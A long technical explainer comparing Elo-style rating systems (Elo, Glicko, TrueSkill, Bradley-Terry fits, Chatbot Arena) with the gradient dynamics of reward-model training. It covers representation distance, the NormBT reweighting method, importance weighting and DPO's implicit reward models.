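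By a rough calculation, this noise gives the rating gap between two equally strong chess players a standard deviation of about 76 points if they keep playing each other with $K = 32$, and about 37 points with $K = 8$. A 76-point gap gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.61 instead of 0.5.

The fluctuations also bias the ratings. In Cortez and Tossounian's two-player simulations, the average rating was too high for the stronger player and too low for the weaker one, but the average predicted result was correct. The logistic curve flattens as the rating gap grows, so when a favourite's lead fluctuates, a rise adds less to the predicted win probability than an equal fall removes. The average lead therefore has to be somewhat larger than the true difference in skill for the average prediction to be correct.

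Averaging each rating over time removes most of the noise. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that the averages come close to the true skills after an initial period. Their bound on the mean squared error is, up to a constant factor and with high probability,

$$\frac{e^{4M}}{\lambda n}\left(\eta + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda t}\right)$$

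for $n$ players and $t$ games. More games shrink the second term in the brackets but leave the first, which comes from the bias and falls only with the learning rate $\eta$. $M$ is a limit on how far any player's skill lies from the average. The bound grows quickly with $M$ because lopsided games reveal little. The quantity $\lambda$ measures how fast information spreads through the schedule of games. It is small when players form a long chain, like A, B and C above, and zero when two groups never meet, in which case no method can compare them.

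With a well-connected schedule, the number of games needed per player hardly grows as the league gets larger. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti found that this rate nearly matches the best guarantees for methods that fit all the games at once. Their proof caps the ratings at $M$, which real rating systems don't usually do, and it assumes results follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Why Chatbot Arena stopped using sequential Elo

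Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. It launched in May 2023 with a leaderboard based on Elo. By December it had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, and LMSYS, the research group that ran it, replaced Elo's sequential updates with a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post announcing the change, reports that ratings varied too much under the sequential method. The team had tried to find a K-factor that kept ratings stable and still let new models climb quickly. It then settled on averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orders of the votes. The averages were steady, but their confidence intervals were too wide because they still included the noise of the sequential method.

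Elo's method suits a federation whose players change over time and whose results arrive from around the world. LMSYS had every vote in one place and most of its models never changed, so it could find the ratings that made all the votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The average ratings and the ranking barely changed. The main gain was in the confidence intervals, which now reflected the evidence and were wider for new models with few votes.

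The batch fit requires each model to stay the same, so LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one. The older version was rated 1201 and the newer one 1152, which predicts a 57% win rate for the older version. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a sequential rating never converges, but it can follow a change in the data that a batch fit would average away.

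### Ratings that record their own uncertainty

Elo's update treats a newcomer's rating and a veteran's as equally reliable. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* calls this the system's "fundamental weakness", because a well-measured player's rating keeps swinging with each result. A federation can give newcomers a larger K-factor, but their opponents can still lose points to someone whose rating is mostly a guess.

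Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from 1995, stores a second number for each player, the rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of the estimate of that player's strength. The correspondence chess federation ICCF (2025), whose rating algorithm extends Glicko, explains that a result should change a player's rating less when the opponent's rating is unreliable.

For one game, with $q = \ln 10 / 400$, Glicko changes A's rating by

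$$\frac{q\,g_B\,(S_A - E_A)}{1/RD_A^2 + q^2 g_B^2 E_A(1 - E_A)}$$

The factor $g_B = 1/\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_B^2/\pi^2}$ is close to 1 when B's rating is reliable and shrinks as the rating becomes less certain. Glicko also multiplies the rating gap by $g_B$ before calculating $E_A$, which moves the prediction toward one half.

The numerator still contains the prediction error. The denominator adds two amounts of information about A. The first, $1/RD_A^2$, comes from earlier games. The second comes from this game and contains the factor $p(1 - p)$ from the Fisher information. After the game, A's new RD is one over the square root of this sum. A player who has played many games has a small RD, which makes the sum large and the step small.

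The next table applies the formula to the same upset, the 1400 player's win over the 1600 player. Newcomers typically have an RD of 350, and established players an RD of 50.

| System | Change for the winner | Change for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, $K = 32$ | +24.3 | −24.3 |
| Glicko, both RDs 50 | +10.6 | −10.6 |
| Glicko, winner's RD 350, loser's 50 | +305 | −6.5 |
| Glicko, winner's RD 50, loser's 350 | +6.5 | −305 |

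The newcomer who wins gains 305 points, and the established opponent loses 6.5. The winner's RD also falls from 350 to 266, so the next result will change their rating less. Glicko raises the RD of a player who stops competing, because an old rating becomes a less reliable measure of skill over time.

TrueSkill, a later system, also stores an estimate and an uncertainty for each player, and scales the step by the player's own variance. Because it uses the normal distribution, as Thurstone did, instead of the logistic curve, there is no limit on how far a surprising result can move a rating. With the uncertainties held fixed, the factor that replaces the prediction error is 0.80 for evenly matched players, 1.53 when the winner was one standard deviation behind, and 3.28 when the winner was three behind, and it keeps growing as the gap widens.

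Ordinary reward model training keeps no record like the RD, so it can't scale its steps by uncertainty in this way.

### How well Elo predicts when its model is wrong

The convergence proofs assume that results follow the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on eight datasets, covering online chess, Go, Scrabble and StarCraft, professional tennis, the board game Renju, the card game Hearthstone and votes from Chatbot Arena.

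They split each dataset at random and fitted ratings to one half. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the other half, with and without the first set of ratings as extra inputs. If the model were correct, the extra inputs would add nothing to the ratings fitted to the second half. Including them improved the fit by more than would be expected by chance, so the test rejected the model.

This test didn't reject the model for Hearthstone or Chatbot Arena. The researchers then designed different inputs that could capture cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A, and with those inputs the test rejected the model for both datasets. That evidence is weaker because the new inputs were chosen after the first test didn't reject the model, but a third version, based on the running Elo ratings, also rejected it for both. With so many games, though, a test can detect departures from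 the model that are too small to matter in practice.

The researchers then compared how well Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and two more flexible systems predicted the next game. Elo2k gives each player two short lists of numbers instead of one rating, so it can represent cycles. The pairwise method estimates a separate win rate for every pair of players. The table gives each system's average loss. Lower is better, and predicting a 50% chance for every game would give 0.693.

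| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
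| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Plain Elo predicted better than Elo2k on five of the eight datasets. Elo2k did better on Go, Hearthstone and, very slightly, chess. TrueSkill did best on Go and chess, so at least one system with a single rating per player beat Elo2k on every dataset except Hearthstone.

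Tang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data per player. A flexible system can describe the games more accurately, but it has more numbers to learn. The StarCraft dataset has about 22,000 players, or 243 million possible pairs, but only 427,000 games. Most pairs never meet, so a method that learns each pair separately has very little data to learn from. When the researchers kept the win probabilities fixed and increased the number of games tenfold, the advantage tended to shift to the flexible systems. Chatbot Arena has plenty of votes per model, yet Elo2k gains nothing there, because the best possible Elo2k fit is hardly better than the best possible Bradley-Terry fit.

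The mathematical part of the explanation treats Elo as online gradient descent, which updates its parameters after each new result. Regret is the amount by which Elo's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight. For $N$ players and $T$ games, the average regret per game is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$. This bound holds even if players change or the results don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it guarantees good predictions only when some fixed set of ratings would have predicted well. It also requires a learning rate that falls over time. The experiments used such a rate, tuned separately for each dataset, so they don't show how well Elo would do with a constant K-factor of 32.

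A model can also predict well on average and still get the ranking badly wrong. Tang and colleagues constructed a league of five players in which player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games. Player 2 would also beat the weakest player 99% of the time, but plays only the strongest and fourth-strongest players. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry fit matches the win rates for every pairing that was played, yet it predicts that player 3 would beat player 2 98% of the time. Confidence intervals calculated from 10,000 simulated games also placed player 3 far above player 2.

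### Five assumptions in the comparison with reward models

Some methods do use Elo ratings as rewards. *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (2024) gives whole trajectories, or sequences of actions, their own Elo ratings and trains a reinforcement learning system on them. Most reward models have no such table, because a neural network computes each score from the text. Someone who explains their training as Elo for answers is therefore making five assumptions:

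1. Each item has its own stored score, and a comparison changes only the scores of the two items in it.
2. The winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses.
3. The size of the step is a constant multiplied by the prediction error.
4. Items meet repeatedly, so later comparisons can correct a score that an earlier one pushed too far.
5. All scores share one scale, so the gap between any two of them has a meaning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using one scale for prompts from different domains to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker.

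## Why equally surprising comparisons change the parameters by different amounts

Elo's formula multiplies the prediction error by a constant called the K-factor, so two equally surprising results change ratings by the same amount if the players have the same K-factor. In a reward model, the multiplier depends on how differently the network represents the two responses, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly can change the parameters more than a pair it ranks wrongly.

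The size of the gradient derived earlier, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared slopes, is

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert = (1 - p)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta d\rVert$$

The sensitivity of the gap, $\lVert\nabla_\theta d\rVert$, has a simple exact value for the score head but only an upper bound for the backbone, and that bound requires an extra assumption.

### The score head

Both scores use the same weights $w$ and the same constant $b$. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant and leaves

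$$d = w \cdot \Delta h, \qquad \Delta h = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$$

Raising one weight slightly changes the gap by that increase times the matching entry of $\Delta h$. The gradient of the gap with respect to the weights is therefore $\Delta h$ itself, and the size of the loss gradient for the score head is exactly

$$\lVert\nabla_w L\rVert = (1 - p)\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

The length $\lVert\Delta h\rVert$ is the representation distance. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derived this equation, and Xie and colleagues later used it to explain why a reward model learns less from some pairs than from others.

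The table compares two hypothetical pairs of responses. In one, the responses are nearly identical and the model ranks them in the wrong order, while in the other they are very different and the model ranks them correctly. The last row gives the change in each pair's own gap after one update to the score head with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Misranked near-duplicate | Correctly ranked dissimilar pair |
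|---|---|---|
| Score gap | −0.5 | 1 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Representation distance | 0.5 | 4 |
| Size of the head's gradient | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Change in the gap | 0.016 | 0.43 |

The misranked pair has more than twice the prediction error, but its gradient is less than a third as large. The difference in the last row is greater still, because distance counts twice there. The update adds $\eta(1 - p)\Delta h$ to the weights, and the new weights then multiply $\Delta h$ again to give the new gap. The gap therefore grows by

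$$\eta(1 - p)\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

The responses in the dissimilar pair are eight times as far apart, so the same prediction error would move their gap 64 times as far. Their prediction error is smaller, so the gap moves about 28 times as far. If training used only the near-duplicate pair and changed only the head, the model would need 36 updates to put the two responses in the right order. If each response had its own adjustable number instead, five updates would be enough.

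Elo's rule is the special case in which the two items in every pair are the same distance apart, because the list $x$ that describes a game has length $\sqrt{2}$ whoever is playing. Putting that length into the formula gives the familiar gap change of $2\eta(1 - p)$.

At the other extreme, the distance can be zero. *Patterning in Practice* reports that cutting long texts to a maximum length left 2,504 of the 77,012 comparisons in the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference with identical chosen and rejected responses. The gap for such a pair is 0 and the prediction error is 0.5, but the comparison doesn't change any parameter.

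### The backbone

The loss pushes the chosen representation in the direction of $w$ and the rejected one in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues show that each push has strength $(1 - p)\lVert w\rVert$, regardless of the distance between the representations. That distance still affects how much the backbone's parameters change, because the same parameters produce both representations. If the two texts are almost the same, any parameter change that moves one representation moves the other in almost the same way, so the two pushes nearly cancel.

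Let $J_c$ and $J_r$ be the matrices of slopes that give the effect of each backbone parameter on each entry of the chosen and rejected representations. The backbone's gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi L = -(1 - p)\,(J_c - J_r)^{\top} w$$

where $\phi$ stands for the backbone's parameters. To connect this to distance, Xie and colleagues assume that the network is smooth in a particular sense: for some constant $c$,

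$$\lVert J_c - J_r\rVert \le c\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

Adding the head's exact gradient then puts the size of the whole gradient between two limits:

$$(1 - p)\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert \;\le\; (1 - p)\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert\,\sqrt{1 + c^2\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The lower limit comes from the head alone and needs no assumption. The upper limit assumes that when two texts have similar representations, any change in the parameters changes their rewards similarly. But two quite different texts could have almost the same representation while their rewards change differently, and then the limit would fail or $c$ would have to be very large. A large $c$ would leave a wide range between the two limits, so they don't prove that the full gradient grows in proportion to distance.

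Xie and colleagues therefore computed the full sensitivity of the gap for real pairs and compared it with the representation distance. The correlation was 0.93 for a model built on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. For one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of reward model training and 0.93 after some training. Distance is a good guide to the size of the full update, though a weaker one early in training for at least one base model.

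### Distances in real preference data

Xie and colleagues isolated the effect of representation distance by grouping comparisons with nearly equal prediction errors and measuring the gradient for each comparison. Within every group, the gradient grew steadily with representation distance.

They also compared the four categories of RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs for testing reward models. The categories are ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients on average. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other answers it, so the texts have little in common. A reasoning pair may be two programs with a single difference.

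In one such pair, both programs are meant to return the largest prime factor of a number that isn't itself prime, and both try every possible divisor. The correct program checks whether each divisor is prime, but the wrong one checks whether the original number is prime, which it never is, so the function always returns 1. Although the programs differ by only one letter, a reward model trained in the usual way gave the wrong program the higher score.

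The two factors in the gradient also limit each other. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on four small backbones and found that the length of the weight vector $w$ stayed close to 1, while the average representation distance grew during training. When $\lVert w\rVert$ is 1, the gap can't be larger than the distance, because

$$|d| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

A pair at distance 0.5 then has a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 and a prediction error between 0.38 and 0.62. The model can misrank such a pair, but not with high confidence. A gap of −3, which gives a prediction error of 0.95, requires a distance of at least 3. Near-duplicates therefore get small updates partly because the distance between them is small and partly because the model can't make a large error on them until it learns to represent them differently.

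### NormBT

Xie and colleagues presented a correction called NormBT at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that is smaller for more distant pairs:

$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is a running average of the distance. After each batch, $\mu$ becomes 90% of its old value plus 10% of the batch's average distance. The training program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise training could lower the loss just by moving the two representations apart, which shrinks the weight.

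The ideal weight would use the full sensitivity of the gap instead of the distance, but computing that sensitivity for every pair requires extra backward passes through the network. NormBT adds almost no computation because the network already produces the representations when it scores the pair.

If the running average is 2, the near-duplicate in the example gets a weight of 4 and the dissimilar pair a weight of 0.5. The head's gradients become 1.24 and 0.54, which have the same ratio as the prediction errors. Under NormBT, however, the change in the gap still depends on the distance. With the learning rate of 0.1, the near-duplicate's gap grows by 0.062 and the dissimilar pair's by 0.215. The distance contributes to the gap change twice, and dividing by it removes only one of those contributions. Removing both would require dividing by the square of the distance.

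### Results on small reward models

Xie and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using two datasets of about 80,000 comparisons each. One was a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which combines several public collections, and the other was Skywork-Reward-Preference. They updated every parameter and made one pass over the data. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, when NormBT replaced the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

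| Backbone | Training data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

For Gemma trained on Unified-Feedback, reasoning accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7%, which accounts for the entire gain in that model's average. For Llama trained on Skywork, lower scores on chat and safety offset part of the reasoning gain. The published average for the ordinary Llama model trained on Unified-Feedback is 75.2%, but its four category scores average 74.7%. If the category scores are right, NormBT's average gain in that setting was 2.3 points instead of 1.7.

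Small gains on a benchmark can come from luck in a single training run. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds per method on 40,000 pairs. The average gain was 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.6, and the reasoning gain was 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1. Both gains are about 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

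Among RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was clearest at small distances, as the theory predicts. On three harder test suites, its average score was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher. Code questions in RM-Bench, one of these suites, were an exception, with both models at about 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing.

To test how well the reward models select responses, the researchers generated up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, took the one each model scored highest, and scored these selections with a larger reward model. Responses selected by models trained with NormBT scored higher than those selected by models trained with the ordinary loss or with the baselines that used margins or label smoothing. The larger reward model had itself learned from the full Unified-Feedback dataset, so its scores are only indirect evidence of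 human preferences.

### What the running average contributes

Removing the running average reduced the Gemma model's RewardBench average from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the 72.3% it scored with the ordinary loss. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to distances drifting during training. The backbone keeps changing how it represents text, so a weight based on distance alone also keeps changing the overall size of the updates.

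Within one batch, however, every pair has the same $\mu$, so $\mu$ cannot change the pairs' relative weights. The 5.8-point drop must therefore come from the size of whole updates rather than the balance between close and distant pairs. In this setting, the harm from a poorly controlled step size outweighed the benefit of rebalancing the pairs. The researchers tuned the ordinary loss's learning rate with a grid search, which makes it less likely that NormBT's gain came only from a better overall step size.

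Two other distance measures gave lower average accuracy than the ordinary loss. Using the angle between the representations gave 71.9%, and averaging the vectors over the whole text instead of using only the last one gave 69.7%. The distance that worked is the one in the head's exact gradient, which supports the explanation behind NormBT. But the two failures also show that reducing the influence of dissimilar pairs does not always help. Simpler methods may achieve part of the benefit. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each whole update, raised reasoning accuracy to 78.0%, a gain about half as large as NormBT's.

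### Is the distance a spurious signal?

Xie and colleagues describe the effect of distance as "spurious learning signals" because distance reflects how the backbone currently represents text rather than how wrong the model is. For example, a programming error can make an answer worthless while barely changing its representation. The model then gets the weakest correction on the distinctions it has not yet learned to make.

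The distance is part of the true gradient of the likelihood, because a change in the weights affects distant pairs more than close ones. Calling it "spurious" is therefore misleading, although the complaint is reasonable as a criticism of what the training achieves. A method that removes the distance minimises a different loss, in which some comparisons count more than others.

Distant pairs can also be more informative, because the Fisher information that Shen and colleagues used grows with the square of the distance. In the example, the information along the direction of $\Delta h$ is 0.06 for the near-duplicate pair and 3.15 for the dissimilar pair. About 54 comparisons like the near-duplicate would determine the weight along their direction as precisely as one dissimilar comparison does along its own.

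But those two directions may differ, which is the best argument for giving near-duplicates more weight. A refusal and a harmful answer differ in length, tone and content, so a label can't show which difference mattered. The two prime-factor programs differ only in the error. If no distant pair isolates that error, distant pairs don't provide the same information as this one.

The likelihood also doesn't determine how large a step should be. Multiplying every representation by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but makes a gradient step on the head change the gap 100 times as much. Newton's method avoids this by dividing the gradient by the curvature of the loss. Applied to the head with a single comparison, it changes the gap by $1/p$, however far apart the two representations are. So part of the effect NormBT corrects comes from gradient descent rather than the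 Bradley-Terry model.

### When reweighting changes the solution

Suppose some setting of the weights predicts every preference probability correctly. At that setting, the gradients from the two possible labels cancel on average for each pair. NormBT scales a pair's gradient by the same factor whichever response wins, so the gradients still cancel. If the representations stay fixed and there is enough data, NormBT therefore leads to the same solution as the ordinary loss.

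If no setting of the parameters fits every pair, the weights on the pairs affect which errors the model makes. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. The line can't fit all the data, and giving some points more weight changes where it fits badly.

The same can happen with preferences. Imagine a reward model that can use only the length of a response. The longer response wins 70% of the time in dissimilar pairs, whose lengths differ by 4 units, but the shorter one wins 70% of the time in near-duplicate pairs, whose lengths differ by half a unit. There are six near-duplicate pairs for every four dissimilar pairs.

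If the weight on length starts at 0, every comparison has a prediction error of 0.5. The average push per pair, before multiplying by distance, is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 toward the majority preference. Under the ordinary loss, the four dissimilar pairs push the weight up by 4 × 4 × 0.2 = 3.2 and the six near-duplicates push it down by 6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer longer responses. NormBT divides by distance, which changes the pushes to 0.8 up and 1.2 down, so the model learns to prefer shorter responses. It then gets more of the near-duplicates right than it would under the ordinary loss, but most of the dissimilar pairs wrong.

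A real reward model has thousands of parameters and a backbone that can learn new representations, so it may be able to satisfy both groups, in which case the weighting might matter only for a while. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weighting had a strong effect early in training but almost none after many passes over the data, once the networks could classify every training image correctly. They saw the same pattern in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that, for linear models, the weighting does determine the solution on the part of the data that no such model can classify perfectly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that a linear model trained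 on such data chose the more heavily weighted label more often.

Xie and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, which is when weighting should have the most effect. We can't tell from their results whether NormBT reaches a better solution or just learns fine distinctions sooner. If it just learns them sooner, longer training with the ordinary loss might catch up.

Other evidence suggests that weighting can change what a reward model learns, as well as how fast. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted the Skywork pairs to make a 9-billion-parameter reward model depend less on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on RM-Bench pairs where length and formatting favour the worse answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where they favour the better one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The method also swapped the labels of about 5% of the pairs, so weighting may not explain the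 whole effect.

NormBT produced a similar but much smaller trade-off on the same test. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points when style favoured the worse answer and fell by 0.8 points when it favoured the better one. This may be because dissimilar pairs often differ in style, so reducing their influence also weakens the model's preference for length and formatting.

Giving near-duplicates more weight is also risky when labels are unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels can become noisy when responses are too similar. With a running average of 2, a pair at distance 0.1 gets a weight of 20, whether the annotator noticed a subtle error or guessed. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that their datasets were mostly annotated by people or carefully curated, and contained no pairs with equally rated responses.

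Their backbones had only 2 and 3 billion parameters. Larger backbones may already represent a correct program and a faulty one quite differently, which would leave NormBT less to correct.

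## How one comparison changes the scores of other responses

A reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so training it on a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of other responses. This is why a model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can score any text. It is also how a reward model learns preferences that the annotators never meant to express. If the backbone stays fixed, a single formula gives the change in every score.

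### Similarity to the winner minus similarity to the loser

As before, one training step on a pair adds $\eta(1 - p)(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$ to the weights of the score head and leaves the constant $b$ unchanged. Now take any third response, to the same prompt or a different one, and call its representation $h'$. Its score is $w \cdot h' + b$, so the step changes that score by

$$\Delta r' = \eta(1 - p)\; h' \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

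Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* to compare two kinds of reward model. The formula is exact when the backbone is fixed, because the score is then linear in the weights.

Multiplying out the last factor gives $h' \cdot h_{\text{chosen}} - h' \cdot h_{\text{rejected}}$. The inner product of two vectors is large when both are long and point in similar directions, so it works as a measure of similarity. A third response's score therefore rises if it is more similar to the chosen response than to the rejected one, and falls if it is more similar to the rejected one. The prediction error multiplies all of these changes equally, so a more surprising label moves every score further without changing which scores rise and which fall.

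### An example with length and correctness

A simple backbone might represent each response by two numbers, its length and its correctness. The chosen response is $(2, 1)$, fairly long and correct, and the rejected one is $(1, 0)$, short and wrong. The head's weights start at zero, so both scores are 0 and the prediction error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds $0.05 \times (1, 1)$ to the weights. The table shows the effect on these two responses and on two others that nobody compared.

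| Response | Representation | Similarity to chosen | Similarity to rejected | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | +0.15 |
| Rejected | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Long and wrong | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | +0.15 |
| Short and correct | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | +0.10 |

The long wrong response gains as much as the winner, and the model now ranks it above the short correct one. The update gives both features the same weight because the winner was ahead by one unit on each, even though the annotator may have cared only about correctness.

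Another comparison can separate the two features. Suppose an annotator prefers the short correct response to the long wrong one. The score gap was −0.05, so the prediction error is 0.512, and the step adds $0.0512 \times (-2, 1)$. The weights become about −0.05 for length and 0.10 for correctness. The model ranks all four responses sensibly, but it now penalises length because the two responses differed more in length than in correctness. The first winner's score drops from 0.15 to just below zero, even though that response was not part of the second comparison.

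### When the rejected response gains

Putting the rejected response's own representation into the formula shows that its score rises whenever

$$h_{\text{rejected}} \cdot h_{\text{chosen}} > \lVert h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert^2$$

The rejected response's score rises when the chosen representation points in a similar direction to the rejected one and is sufficiently longer. In the example, the dot product of the two representations is 2, which exceeds the rejected representation's squared length of 1. The chosen response's score can also fall. If the annotator had preferred $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, the chosen score would have fallen by 0.05 and the rejected score by 0.15. In both cases, the chosen score still increases relative to the rejected score.

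Adding the two changes together gives

$$\eta(1 - p)\left(\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}\rVert^2 - \lVert h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert^2\right)$$

The update is therefore zero-sum only if the two representations have the same length. Many current language models rescale their final representations to more similar lengths, so the imbalance in a real reward model may be smaller than in this example.

The second assumption in the comparison with Elo, that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, is false in general. Adding one fixed vector to every representation would change how far each score moves by the same amount, so the gaps between scores would stay the same. Whether the loser's score rises therefore depends partly on where the backbone happens to put zero. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons can determine rewards only up to a shift shared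 by all responses to a prompt. Such a shift doesn't change the best policy in the usual form of reinforcement learning, where a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. It does matter when a developer uses the raw score, for example to discard every response below a fixed threshold.

The first assumption, that a comparison changes only the scores of the two items in it, fails in a way that does change predictions. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the gap between them changes by

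$$\eta(1 - p)\,(h_a - h_b) \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

Adding the same amount to every score cannot cancel this. It is how the long wrong response came to score higher than the short correct one, even though neither was used in a comparison.

### Elo as the case with no similarity

Suppose that all representations have length 1 and are orthogonal, so the inner product of any two different ones is zero. The winner's similarity is 1 to itself and 0 to the loser, so its score rises by $\eta(1 - p)$. The loser's score falls by the same amount, and the other scores don't change because those responses have zero similarity to both. This is Elo's update. If the representations all have length $L$ instead of 1, the changes are $L^2$ times as large, which is equivalent to using a different K-factor.

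On a realistic dataset, a score head can't learn from each comparison without changing the scores of other responses. That would require the vectors for different responses to be orthogonal, but vectors with a few thousand entries have room for only a few thousand mutually orthogonal directions, and 80,000 comparisons can involve up to 160,000 different responses. Such a score head also wouldn't be useful, because responses outside the training data would keep the scores they had before training.

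Real representations are far from orthogonal. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured the cosine similarity between representations of different texts, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. The average was 0.61 in one language model and 0.66 in another, and the lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, respectively. These were ordinary language models, but reward models usually start from them. Part of this similarity has no effect on predictions, which depend only on the gaps between scores. If all the representations share a large component, that component makes each comparison shift every score by the same amount, and only the remaining differences between the vectors change the gaps.

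### Language models as implicit reward models

The best-known way to train a language model directly on comparisons is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, which uses the language model's own probabilities as scores:

$$r = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss. A language model used this way is called an implicit reward model, as opposed to an explicit one, which is a network with a score head.

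Reward models with a score head and implicit reward models can share the same starting model, data and loss, but several groups had found that implicit models were worse at ranking responses they hadn't seen. Razin and colleagues traced much of the difference to the last layer. A score head has one list of weights for all text, while an implicit model uses a language model's last layer, which has a separate list for each token in the vocabulary.

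Suppose the responses are single words, and after some prompt the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.2, "no" 0.2 and "never" 0.1. An annotator prefers "yes" to "no". With the backbone fixed, the training step raises the weights for "yes" and lowers those for "no", leaving the other words' weights unchanged. Probabilities must still add up to 1, so the scores of the other words shift as well. For a small step, the scores change in the proportions +0.7 for "yes", −1.3 for "no", and −0.3 for both "certainly" and "never". Because the last two fall equally, the model learns nothing about which of them is better, even though "certainly" means nearly the same as "yes" and "never" nearly the same as "no".

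This update is very close to Elo's, with words in place of players. It raises the winning word's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, by as much as it lowers the losing word's, and leaves all other words' scores unchanged. An explicit reward model would compare representations of the full responses. Its representation of "certainly" may well resemble that of "yes", so a comparison that changes the score of one could also change the score of the other.

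For longer responses, the change in an implicit score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term is the similarity between the contexts in which the two tokens appear, multiplied by a coefficient. Terms from the chosen response count positively and terms from the rejected one negatively. If token $a$ appears in context $A$ and token $b$ in context $B$, the coefficient is

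$$\mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi(a \mid B) - \pi(b \mid A) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid A)\,\pi(v \mid B)$$

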